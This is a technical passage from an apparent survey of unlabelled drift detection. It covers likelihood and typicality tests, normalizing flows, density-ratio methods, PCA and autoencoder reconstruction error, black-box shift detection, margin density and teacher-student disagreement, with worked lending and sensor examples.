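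Suppose income rises by one standard deviation and all other features stay the same. The size of this change is 1 and the mean log-likelihood falls by 0.5, however many features the lender records. With 500 applications in each window and a one-sided t-test at the 5% level, the chance of detecting it is roughly:

| Number of features | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 96% |
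| 50 | 47% |
| 200 | 20% |

A KS test on income alone would find a gap of about 0.38, well above the critical value of 0.09, or about 0.13 after correcting for tests on 200 features. The log-likelihood obscures this shift because it also includes random variation from the 199 features that haven't changed.

Alippi and colleagues also tested changes of size 1 on measurements of wine (11 features) and of subatomic particles (50 features), again with 500 cases per window. The share of changes detected had fallen by almost half at around ten features. Errors in estimating the density made this loss worse, but it also appeared in simulations where the density was known exactly. If every new feature also changes, however, the total change grows with d, and drift may become easier to detect as features are added.

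### Counting unfamiliar cases

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) counts the cases that don't fit instead of averaging. It fits a Gaussian mixture and treats each component as a "regime" of normal behaviour. The drift signal is the share of the current window that lies outside every regime. An operator can also see which regime the cases left and how far outside it they are.

Analysts often draw the boundary at three standard deviations, which works badly when there are many features. A typical case from a bell-shaped distribution with d features lies about √d standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in many features add up. With nine features, 44% of normal cases fall outside this boundary, and with 36 nearly all do. Asadi therefore sets the boundary so that 99% of normal cases fall inside it, or 4.1 standard deviations for six features and 9.7 for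 64.

Asadi tested the method on seven public datasets by mixing anomalies into windows of normal data. On the datasets with 36 and 64 features, the old boundary recognised contaminated windows no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while the new boundary reached AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.89 respectively. When anomalies made up 2% of a window, the method's mean AUROC over all seven datasets was 0.86, and none of eight detectors that compare samples directly, including MMD and a classifier test, exceeded 0.73.

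These tests suit the method because anomalies tend to lie outside the known regimes. Asadi acknowledges that the method can't detect a change in how common the regimes are. If salaried and self-employed applicants each have their own bell curve, the self-employed share can double without any applicant falling outside the known regimes.

*Nearest-neighbour distance* measures how familiar a new case is without assuming bell-shaped distributions. If the k-th closest reference case is far away, the density around the new case must be low. A related method, Local Outlier Factor, compares the density around a case with the density around its neighbours. It identified single anomalies better than the Gaussian mixture on most of Asadi's datasets, but it requires storing all the reference cases.

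Distances to neighbouring inputs don't help detect a shift in which familiar kinds of input only become more or less common. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) monitored language models that choose among fixed options, such as news topics. One of their signals was the distance between each input's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, and a pool of reference embeddings. When they changed how often each option was correct, detectors that used embeddings or the model's confidence missed the shift, but a chi-squared test on the model's predicted answers detected it in 95% to 99% of cases.

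### Normalizing flows and the likelihood paradox

Images have thousands of features with complicated relations between them, which a few bells can't describe. A *normalizing flow* is a neural network f that converts each input into a point z = f(x) and can also run backwards. Training makes the converted points follow a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density of the original input is then

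log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Such a model can assign a higher likelihood to foreign inputs than to new inputs of the kind it was trained on, contrary to what many researchers expected. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, and each bit doubles the density.

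The same thing happened with a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.96 against 1.83), and with two other kinds of generative model. Averaging five flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they "sit inside" it. The earlier example of applicants who cluster around the average shows the same effect on a much smaller scale. Reducing the contrast of the images, which moves every pixel towards grey, also raised their likelihood.

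Their follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposes a two-sided test. The centre of a bell-shaped distribution has the highest density, but with many features hardly any cases fall near it. The test therefore compares a batch's average log-likelihood with the training average and raises an alarm if it is too far above or below. Random batches of held-out in-distribution data determine the threshold.

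With batches of ten images, this test detected the house numbers every time and raised false alarms on 1% of normal batches. But it nearly always failed when a different generative model was trained on the clothing pictures and the new images were letters. The log-likelihoods of the two sets overlapped almost perfectly, and the test flagged only 1% of the batches of letters, even with batches of 25. MMD, which had access to the images as well as the model, detected every batch of letters with batches of ten.

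A better density model wouldn't remove the paradox. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) traces it to *entropy*, which measures how varied a distribution is. For a perfect model of the normal distribution P and a foreign distribution Q,

(average log p under P) − (average log p under Q) = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is the entropy. If the normal data are more varied than the foreign data by more than KL(Q‖P), the right-hand side is negative and the foreign data have the higher likelihood on average.

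Loan files may be less prone to this problem. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets. It generally assigned anomalies higher likelihood than normal cases on only one dataset, where its AUROC was 0.47. Its average AUROC of 0.86 was the highest of 14 methods. They attribute the rarity of the problem to tables having fewer features than images and weaker correlations between them. But they scored individual anomalies, which tend to be unusual by design, whereas drift can also bring in more ordinary cases. A lender that starts to receive only average applicants would still need a two-sided alarm.

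For images, changing the representation helps more than changing the density model. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) tested a diffusion model, a type of generative network. On raw pixels, the model still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper then applied the method to embeddings from pretrained image networks, using everyday photographs as the normal data and four other collections as the out-of-distribution data. The average AUROC was 0.93 with embeddings from DINOv2 but 0.64 with those from MAE. Nearest-neighbour distance did about as well with DINOv2 and slightly better with MAE.

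### Errors in the density model

More data can expose the faults of an imperfect density model, even though it normally makes a monitor more reliable. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, demonstrate this with *probabilistic circuits*, which build a joint distribution from sums and products of simpler distributions. Their detector compares average likelihoods at many points inside the circuit, not only at its output. On five tabular datasets, they trained the circuit on one class and tested whether each method could recognise batches from the other classes.

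| Method | Changes detected, batches of 100 | False alarms, batches of 100 | False alarms, batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods inside the circuit | 99% | 9% | 18% |
| Likelihood at the output | 54% | 7% | 45% |
| Typicality test | 61% | 9% | 75% |
| MMD | 98% | 17% | 81% |

The target false alarm rate was 5%, and every method stayed close to it on data generated by the circuit itself. On real data from the unchanged class, larger batches made the differences between the circuit and the real data detectable. With full-size images of handwritten digits, even the new detector raised false alarms on 82% of unchanged batches of 1,000 images.

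The figure for MMD is high because the set-up compared real batches with artificial cases drawn from the circuit. An operator can largely avoid this problem by keeping some real reference cases. If the lender compares the log-likelihoods of this month's applications with those of held-out applications from the reference period, any error in the model affects both sets alike.

### Estimating the ratio or difference directly

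Some methods directly estimate the ratio r(x) = p_cur(x) / p_ref(x) or the difference p_cur(x) − p_ref(x), because modelling each density in full is harder than finding where the two differ. These methods need both the reference and current samples, so they are also divergence methods.

*Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting* (uLSIF) looks for a function g that is as close as possible to the ratio r, by minimising the average of (g − r)² over the reference distribution. The ratio is unknown, but multiplying it by p_ref gives p_cur. The part of the squared error that depends on g therefore becomes

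(average of g² over reference cases) − 2 × (average of g over current cases)

Both averages can be computed directly from the samples. uLSIF models g as a weighted sum of kernels and finds the best weights by solving a set of linear equations, with a penalty on extreme weights.

Without the penalty, the answer for each of the lender's four income bands is its current share divided by its reference share, which gives 0.6, 1, 1 and 1.4. If nothing had changed, every ratio would be 1. The average squared distance from 1 is 0.08, and multiplying it by the 1,000 current applications gives 80, the chi-squared statistic from the earlier example. The ratios also show which applicants have become more common, and they are the weights needed for the usual remedy for covariate shift.

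Density ratios become unstable where the reference window has very few cases. If a type of applicant rises from one in a million to 1%, the ratio is 10,000, and a few such applicants can dominate the result. *Least-squares density difference* (LSDD) fits the difference between the densities in a similar way. The difference in shares for these applicants is just under 0.01, which keeps them from dominating, but also means that a small new group adds little to the signal. LSDD was one of the eight detectors in Asadi's comparison that had trouble when only 2% of a window was new.

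## Signals based on reconstruction error

Reconstruction methods learn to compress the reference inputs into fewer numbers and then restore them. This is a narrower task than estimating how probable every possible input is, as a density model must. Compression works because features are related. For example, an applicant's income predicts the amount requested fairly well. The monitor applies the same compression and restoration to each new input and measures the *reconstruction error*, the difference between the input and its restored version. If the relations between features have changed, the old compression usually loses more information and the error rises.

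### Principal component analysis

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference data vary most and keeps the first k of them. It restores a case in three steps:

1. Subtract the reference mean from the case x.
2. Measure how far the result extends along each of the k directions. These k numbers, the *scores* t₁ to t_k, are the compressed case.
3. Rebuild the case from the scores and the mean. The result is x̂.

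Engineers who monitor factories use two statistics based on PCA. The *squared prediction error* (SPE), also called Q, measures what the compression lost. *Hotelling's T²* measures how unusual the scores are:

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖²

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_k²/λ_k

Here λᵢ is the variance of the i-th score in the reference data. T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, restricted to the retained directions.

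Suppose the lender measures income in units of 50,000 (x₁) and the amount requested in units of 10,000 (x₂). The reference applicants all lie on the line x₂ = x₁, centred at (1, 1), and each feature has a standard deviation of 0.4. PCA keeps one direction, which runs along this line.

| New applicant | Restored as | SPE | T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 0 | 100 |
| (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.6 |
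| (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

The applicant at (5, 5) earns 250,000 and wants 50,000. Both values are ten standard deviations above the mean, but the SPE is zero because the point is on the line. If every applicant's income and requested amount rose fivefold, every SPE would remain zero. The applicant at (1, 2) has an average income but wants twice the usual amount. The nearest point on the line is (1.5, 1.5), so the squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. T² for this applicant is well below the 99% limit, which is about 6.6 if the scores follow a bell curve.

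*Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using T² and SPE together. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) estimates a 99% limit for each from reference data and flags a fault if either exceeds its limit. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) reports that faults in heating and ventilation systems usually appear in the SPE, while T² mostly follows normal changes in operation.

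To detect drift, the lender can compare the average SPE of this month's applications with that of held-out reference applications. Without drift, this average equals the total variance in the directions that PCA discarded. It changes only if the variance or mean of the new data differs in those directions.

### Which directions to monitor

*PCA-based change detection* (PCA-CD), which Qahtan and colleagues introduced in 2015, monitors the scores on the retained components instead of the reconstruction error. It projects the reference and current windows onto these components and estimates the density of the scores on each one. It computes a symmetrised KL divergence between the two windows for each component and passes the largest to a Page-Hinkley test. In the lender's example, PCA-CD would detect a move to (5, 5) but miss a move of the whole population from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), which would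 leave the scores unchanged.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022), in *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, point out that once a projection has removed a low-variance direction, no test on the projected data can detect drift in that direction.

The discarded directions can be more informative than the retained ones. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) cites Tveten's proof that, for two features with a joint bell-shaped distribution, the direction with the least variance is the most sensitive to a change in one mean, an increase in one variance or a change in the correlation. A shift of a given size stands out more where the data normally vary little. In simulations with more features, *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) found the same pattern on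 average, but the most sensitive direction depended strongly on the original correlations and the type of change. These results support monitoring the SPE alongside other signals.

### Autoencoders

PCA can accurately reconstruct only data near a flat surface, such as a line or a plane. If requested amounts rise with income but level off among high earners, the data follow a curve, which an autoencoder can learn. Its *encoder* turns each input into a short list of numbers, the *code*, and its *decoder* rebuilds the input from the code. The operator trains both together to minimise the average reconstruction error on reference inputs. Without nonlinear steps, a fully trained autoencoder learns the same flat surface as PCA, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) explain in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*.

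The Open World Autoencoding Drift Detector (OWADD), from Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, illustrates the whole procedure:

1. Train a small autoencoder on the first batch of 200 cases.
2. Store 1,000 reconstruction errors as the reference.
3. For each later batch, draw 30 errors at random from the reference and 30 from the batch. Use a one-sided t-test at the 5% level to check whether the new errors are larger.
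4. Repeat the draw and the test 15 times. Raise an alarm if more than 30% of the tests, meaning at least five, are significant.
5. After an alarm, train the autoencoder further on the current batch and collect a new reference.

OWADD saves memory by storing one reconstruction error per reference case instead of 50 features. But its first reference includes the errors on the 200 training cases, and autoencoders usually reconstruct their training cases better than new ones. New data can therefore have slightly higher errors than the reference even when the distribution hasn't changed. An operator can avoid this by using only held-out cases to set the threshold.

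Other detectors monitor the errors differently. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) describes ADD, which compares each batch's errors with those of the previous batch, so it can miss a slow change. AECDD applies a Kolmogorov test to old and new errors, according to *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), so it can detect a change in their distribution even if their mean stays the same.

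In *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026) update their signal after every case. For each error e, they compute (e − μ)² − σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the reference errors. This value averages zero without drift and above zero if the mean error rises or the errors become more variable. Their detector keeps a running sum of these values, much like the Page-Hinkley test, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. They cap extreme errors first, so that one faulty record can't trigger an alarm by itself.

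Some detectors use an encoder only to compress the data, without using the reconstruction error. *A method to benchmark high-dimensional process drift detection* (2024), for example, applies MMD to an autoencoder's codes. Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, take their compressed features from a network that has no decoder. Such tests respond to different changes from those that raise the reconstruction error. In the lender's example, the code is the position along the line, so a test on the codes detects a move to (5, 5) but misses the move to (0.5, 1.5). The reconstruction error rises only for the second move.

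### Broken correlations and faulty sensors

Reconstruction works best when features that normally move together stop doing so. In the earlier example where the correlation between income and loan size reversed, PSI and the KS test on single features did not detect the change. Suppose the lender codes low income and small loans as −1, and high income and large loans as +1. PCA with one component reconstructs the two matching combinations perfectly and gives the other two an SPE of 2. The mismatched combinations rise from 20% to 80% of applicants, so the average SPE rises from 0.4 to 1.6.

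*Improving Real-Time Concept Drift Detection using a Hybrid Transformer-Autoencoder Framework* (2025) gives the example of shuffled prices. If a data error assigns prices to the wrong products, the price column contains the same values as before and its PSI is zero. An autoencoder that has learned what each kind of product costs can still detect the error.

For the same reason, reconstruction error can reveal small faults in correlated sensors. Suppose two thermometers in a tank have readings with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.1. One thermometer then starts reading 1 degree too high. Because this shift is only a fifth of the sensor's standard deviation, a KS test on that sensor alone would need about 300 independent readings to detect it more often than not. The SPE for the pair is half the squared difference between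 the readings, so its average rises from 0.005 to about 0.5, and a single pair of readings is enough to raise an alarm.

Reconstruction error doesn't identify the cause of a change. When two thermometers disagree, PCA splits the discrepancy equally between them, and a third would be needed to show which one is wrong. In experiments with industrial sensors, *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments* (2021) found that the reconstruction loss could not distinguish a real change in the environment from a deteriorating sensor. The autoencoder's uncertainty estimates did differ between the two cases, but the paper leaves a detailed analysis to later work.

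The reference features must also be correlated for PCA reconstruction error to reveal a shift. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues where correlations rose from 0 to 0.08, the 100 reference features were independent, so PCA would have had no real structure to learn and its average error would barely have changed.

### When unfamiliar inputs have low errors

The zero error at (5, 5) illustrates a general limitation. Bouman and Heskes prove that PCA and linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct some inputs at any distance from the reference data, because the retained surface extends without limit. Many modern autoencoders use *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far beyond the training data, these units stop switching on and off, so the network can behave like a linear one and extend the surface outwards.

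Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with codes of only two numbers. By searching through the possible codes, they found an artificial image that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. With the digits 0 and 1, they found a mixture of the two whose error was also far below that of every training image. Inputs unlike the training data can therefore have low errors, whether they lie between the familiar groups or beyond them.

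These were deliberate searches, so they don't show how often real drift would produce such images. The problem didn't appear with every choice of digits or every random starting point, and some low-error regions vanished and returned during training. But an operator who has only normal data can't tell in advance which changes the autoencoder will miss.

A code that is too large causes another failure, because the network can learn to copy any input, familiar or not. A smaller code prevents simple copying, but the experiment on digits shows that it doesn't remove the blind spot.

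An image's reconstruction error also depends on how much detail the image contains. If every pixel moves halfway towards its average value in the reference images, PCA's squared error falls to a quarter, although the images have clearly changed. The low-contrast images that received high likelihoods in the previous section pose a similar problem. More detailed images can raise the error, even if they show familiar objects. An alarm that responds to both higher and lower errors would catch many of these changes, but most reconstruction detectors respond only to a rise. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos acknowledge that their statistic can miss shifts that lower the error.

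Reconstruction error can miss a shift in a rare feature, even one that matters a great deal to the deployed model. Suppose 1% of applicants have a recent bankruptcy, which the lender records as 1, with 0 for everyone else. If the share rises to 3% and the compression ignores this feature, the average squared error grows by only about 0.02. If the total error has a standard deviation of 3 between applicants, chance typically moves the average over 1,000 applications by about 0.1. A direct count would show 30 bankruptcies instead of the expected 10, which is more than six standard deviations higher.

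Dividing each feature's error by its usual size would make the bankruptcies much more visible, but it would also give more weight to noise in features that the deployed model hardly uses. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) tests PCA with and without such rescaling.

### Comparisons with other detectors

Komorniczak compared OWADD with six other detectors on 1,800 artificial streams, each with 50 features and 200 batches of 200 cases. The streams contained up to four sudden shifts in the existing classes. Three to seven new classes also appeared over time, and each appearance counted as a change. The table shows results for four of the detectors on streams with three new classes, for the least clearly and most clearly separated classes. Distances are in batches, and lower is better.

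| Detector | Alarm to nearest change, least separated | Alarm to nearest change, most separated | Change to nearest alarm, least separated | Change to nearest alarm, most separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 7.3 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 |
| KS | 11.7 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| D3 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| PADD | 11.4 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

PADD, which runs repeated t-tests on the outputs of a neural network, raised an alarm close to every change, but many of its alarms were far from any change. OWADD's alarms were closer to actual changes. When classes were clearly separated, OWADD also beat KS and D3 on both measures, which makes sense because new classes then lie far from the data the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct. When classes were poorly separated, KS and D3 raised alarms closer to each change than OWADD did.

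The comparison somewhat favours OWADD. The KS detector tested only the average of each case's 50 features, so it could miss changes that a test on every feature would find. Komorniczak also tuned all the detectors for these streams in advance, but operators seldom have a record of known changes to tune them on.

Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos compared their running sum with MMD and a nearest-neighbour test at detecting when a simulated flying target left its usual spiral path, 50 steps into each run. The errors came from a filter that predicts the target's next position, so this experiment involves prediction errors rather than compression errors. In 1,000 simulations, their detector missed no changes and took 20.5 steps on average to detect them. The nearest-neighbour test missed at least 13% of changes in every set-up.

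MMD failed on the raw positions. On the filter's errors, it took 20.6 to 20.8 steps to detect a change with the best window sizes and missed at most 0.5% of changes. Removing the target's predictable movement therefore made MMD effective, but the nearest-neighbour test still missed between 13% and 87% of changes on the filter's errors.

They also trained an autoencoder on harmless network traffic and used a related sequential test to detect denial-of-service attacks. The test needed six traffic records on average, missed 0.4% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.8% of harmless sequences. A monitor that averaged the autoencoder's errors over a fixed window needed at least 20 records to match this accuracy.

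*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* compared PCA with divergence measures when P(Y|X) changed and P(X) did not. It built a simulator from a survey of mental health in the technology industry and used it to test a model that predicts whether an employee has sought treatment. Over 20 steps, the simulator gradually halved the strength of the link between reporting that mental health interferes with work and seeking treatment, and the model's precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

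The PCA monitor compressed 22 features to five components and was set to raise an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeded its reference mean by three standard deviations. The input distribution was the same throughout, and the monitor correctly raised no alarms, as the error stayed close to its starting value of 0.205. The largest Jensen-Shannon divergence of any feature exceeded its alarm threshold at nine of the first 15 settings, and these were all false alarms.

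## Raw features, embeddings or model outputs: what to compare

An operator can run the same tests on the recorded features, a compressed version of them, the deployed model's predictions, or numbers that describe how the model arrived at those predictions. Each choice, or *representation*, makes some changes easier to detect and others impossible to detect.

A representation loses information whenever it gives different inputs the same value. Suppose 30% of the lender's applicants are salaried with high debts and 10% are self-employed with low debts, and the model gives both groups a 12% risk of default. If the two shares swap, the total variation distance between the old and new applicant distributions is 0.20. But the distribution of the model's scores stays the same, so no test on the scores can detect the swap, however many applications arrive.

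Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that, for any compression, it is easy to construct a shift in the inputs that leaves the distribution of the compressed data unchanged. They suspect such shifts are very rare unless someone creates them on purpose. That seems plausible for a general-purpose compression, but less so for model outputs, because a good model gives the same answer to inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways.

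Compression can still make a test more sensitive in practice, because tests lose power when they have to compare many features that haven't changed.

### Raw features and embeddings

Tests on raw features can detect any change in what the lender records, including faults in the data. Testing each feature separately also shows the operator which one to investigate. But these tests take no account of the model, so a shift in a field the model never uses can raise an alarm as easily as a shift in the credit score.

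For images and text, a single pixel or letter means little, so operators often compare embeddings from a neural network. This comparison can detect only the differences that the network represents. Two embeddings of the same images can give very different results, as the comparison of DINOv2 and MAE showed.

*TabMF* (2026) turns whole tables into embeddings. On nine tasks from the TableShift benchmark, the distance between the embeddings of the original and shifted data had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the model's average drop in accuracy, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. The best existing embedding reached 0.85. Nine tasks are too few to show which embedding is better, as the paper acknowledges. The correlation also compares different tasks, whereas a lender needs to know whether a larger distance means a larger drop in accuracy for one model. The lender also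 needs an embedding that it can compute without the missing labels.

### Black box shift detection

*Black box shift detection* compares the deployed model's outputs in the two windows, without using the model's internals. Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced it in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* to detect and measure label shift.

Suppose that, on old labelled loans, the lender's model flagged 60% of the eventual defaulters and 10% of the eventual repayers as high-risk. Under label shift these two rates stay the same, because the features within each class keep their distribution. If a share π of applicants will default, then

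share flagged = 0.60π + 0.10(1 − π)

If a lender's model flags 60% of applicants who will default and 10% of those who won't, it flags 13.5% of all applicants when the default rate is 7%. If it starts to flag 17% and those two rates haven't changed, the default rate must have risen to 14%. The lender can infer this only because the model flags the two groups at different rates. A model that flagged 30% of both groups would flag 30% of applicants whatever the default rate.

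With more than two classes, the *confusion matrix*, which records how often the model predicts each class for each true class, must be invertible. The model can be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated, although a better model gives more precise estimates. In this example, chance typically moves the estimated default rate by about two percentage points in a month with 1,000 applications. The estimate from the self-employed share alone moved by about five points.

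The estimated default rate is valid only under label shift, but the test for a change doesn't need that assumption. If the distribution of a fixed model's outputs changes, P(X) must have changed. P(X) can also change without changing that distribution, as the two groups with a 12% risk showed.

### The comparison by Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues ran an influential early comparison of representations on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. They compared unchanged images with samples of 10 to 10,000 images that they had altered in one of the following ways:

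- adding random noise, at three strengths;
- rotating, moving and enlarging the images, at three strengths;
- making *adversarial* changes, which are small alterations calculated to mislead a classifier;
- removing images of one class;
- removing images of one class and also applying the medium rotation, movement and enlargement;
- keeping only images of one class and applying the same medium changes.

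The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and the researchers repeated every test on five random splits of the data, using a 5% significance level. They tested raw pixels and four methods that reduced each image to 32 numbers: PCA, random projections, and the codes of a trained and an untrained autoencoder. They also tested the ten class probabilities from an image classifier (its *softmax* outputs), the class it predicted, and a *domain classifier*, the classifier test described earlier.

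For representations with several numbers, Rabanser and colleagues either ran a KS test on each number, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, or ran one MMD test on all the numbers together. They used at most 1,000 images with MMD to limit computing time. The table shows the share of shifts that some combinations of representation and test detected.

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
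|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Predicted class, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the class probabilities did best overall, which is convenient because any classifier that outputs probabilities can then serve as its own drift detector. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, probably because it needs half of the images for training. With MMD, the autoencoder didn't need to be trained for its compression to be useful. The untrained version detected at least as many shifts as the trained one at every sample size (43% against 38% with 100 images).

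These averages depend on the mix of shifts the researchers chose. With 100 images, KS tests on the class probabilities detected 93% of the shifts that both altered and removed images, but only 7% of those that just removed images of one class. Even with 10,000 images, the tests detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time. Such a test also gets less information from the lender's model, which outputs one probability, while an image classifier with ten classes outputs ten.

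A detectable shift does not always make a classifier less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. They trained a classifier on views from 0° to 175° and compared those views with ones from 180° to 355°. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. When the researchers mixed all the angles at random, the tests correctly found no shift.

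They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had treated as random samples of the same data. Many of the images that differed most were sixes, which leaned slightly further to the right in the training set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but this shift was also harmless.

Pullu and colleagues later repeated the tests on raw pixels and random projections. Their detection rates were within one percentage point of the originals for MMD with 1,000 images and for the KS test on pixels with 10,000. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their KS tests never detected adversarial changes and MMD detected them 7% of the time, because these changes barely alter the distribution of any pixel. KS tests on the model's class probabilities did much better in the original study, detecting 83% of adversarial shifts at that sample size, averaged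 over both image sets.

In the X-ray study by Kore and colleagues, a detector that used only the model's outputs also did nearly as well as the best one, which combined the outputs with an autoencoder's codes. The codes therefore held some information that the outputs lacked.

### Inputs near the decision boundary

A shift in the model's scores may not affect its decisions. If the lender rejects everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, a fall in typical predicted risk from 4% to 2% changes no decision, but most tests on the scores would raise an alarm. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes *margin density drift detection* (MD3), which is meant to avoid such alarms. It tracks only the *margin density*, the share of cases that are hard to classify because they lie near the boundary between the classes.

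A linear support vector machine already defines such a region, called the margin. For a case with features x, it computes w·x + b, where w and b are learned in training, and assigns the class by the sign of the result. The case is in the margin if the result is between −1 and 1. For other kinds of model, MD3 trains an ensemble, such as 20 decision trees that each use a random half of the features. It counts a case as uncertain if the trees' average probabilities for the two classes differ by no more than 0.5.

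MD3 then works as follows:

1. Estimate the normal margin density and its standard deviation from the training data.
2. Update a running average of the margin density after every new case.
3. If this average is more than a set number of standard deviations above or below normal, obtain labels for the next batch of cases. Sethi and Kantardzic used two standard deviations.
4. If the labels show that accuracy has dropped by a similar margin, retrain the model.

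The first two steps need no new labels, but the last two do. A lender could therefore get as far as suspecting drift, but would then have to wait a year to confirm it.

Sethi and Kantardzic compared the signal with the Hellinger distance on artificial data. The table shows the changes for a support vector machine.

| Change in the data | Error rate | Margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
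| One feature shifts and affects the boundary | +0.19 | +0.43 | 0.33 |
| Cases move away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Cases move towards the boundary | +0.05 | +0.42 | 0.58 |
| An irrelevant feature shifts | 0 | +0.02 | 0.27 |
| Tightly packed classes shift | +0.41 | −0.72 | 0.82 |
| All features shift, far from the boundary | +0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

Margin density did not respond to the two harmless changes, whereas the Hellinger distance was the same whether cases moved away from the boundary or towards it. In the last row, the error rate rose by 50 percentage points but margin density hardly changed, because the model was confident in its wrong predictions. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic shifts rare and recommend catching them with methods that detect novel cases.

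They then created drift in six public datasets by swapping values between some of the features within one class. When they swapped the least informative quarter of the features, accuracy barely changed. MD3 raised no alarms on any dataset, while HDDDM, which monitors the Hellinger distance, raised 12. When they swapped the most informative quarter, both methods detected the drift on every dataset. MD3 also raised one alarm that the labels didn't confirm, and HDDDM raised six.

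On four real datasets of spam, phishing websites and network attacks, MD3 raised two alarms that labels did not confirm, and HDDDM raised seven. MD3 needed labels for 5% to 19% of the data, and the retrained model was almost as accurate as one monitored with every label.

MD3 works poorly with a model that relies on few features. If several features normally agree and one shifts, their conflicting evidence pushes cases into the margin. A model that uses only the shifted feature has no such conflict and can remain confident. With a logistic regression designed to use as few features as possible, MD3 found no drift in the phishing data, and accuracy stayed at 86.9%, the same as without monitoring. The other versions reached more than 90%. A lender with a simple scorecard could train a separate ensemble just for monitoring, as Sethi and Kantardzic did in some of their tests.

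Margin density, described as a way to track P(Y|X) without labels, can do so only when a change in P(Y|X) comes with a change in the inputs near the decision boundary. Like any other quantity computed from X by a fixed model, it stays the same under pure concept drift.

### A second model that imitates the first

*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) detects drift by tracking how often two models disagree. It first trains the *teacher*, the model that makes the predictions, and then trains a *student* on the same data with the teacher's predictions in place of the true labels. In use, both models predict every new case, and a Page-Hinkley test raises an alarm if the student starts to differ from the teacher more often. Measuring this disagreement requires no new true labels, so STUDD can use a standard error-based detector without them.

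The two models tend to disagree where the training data are sparse, so STUDD can respond when unfamiliar cases become more common. It misses shifts in which the student still predicts the teacher's outputs well, even if those outputs are wrong. In the experiments, both models were random forests. A random forest usually reproduces nearly all of its training labels, so the student was probably close to a second forest trained on the same labels, and likely to share many of the teacher's mistakes.

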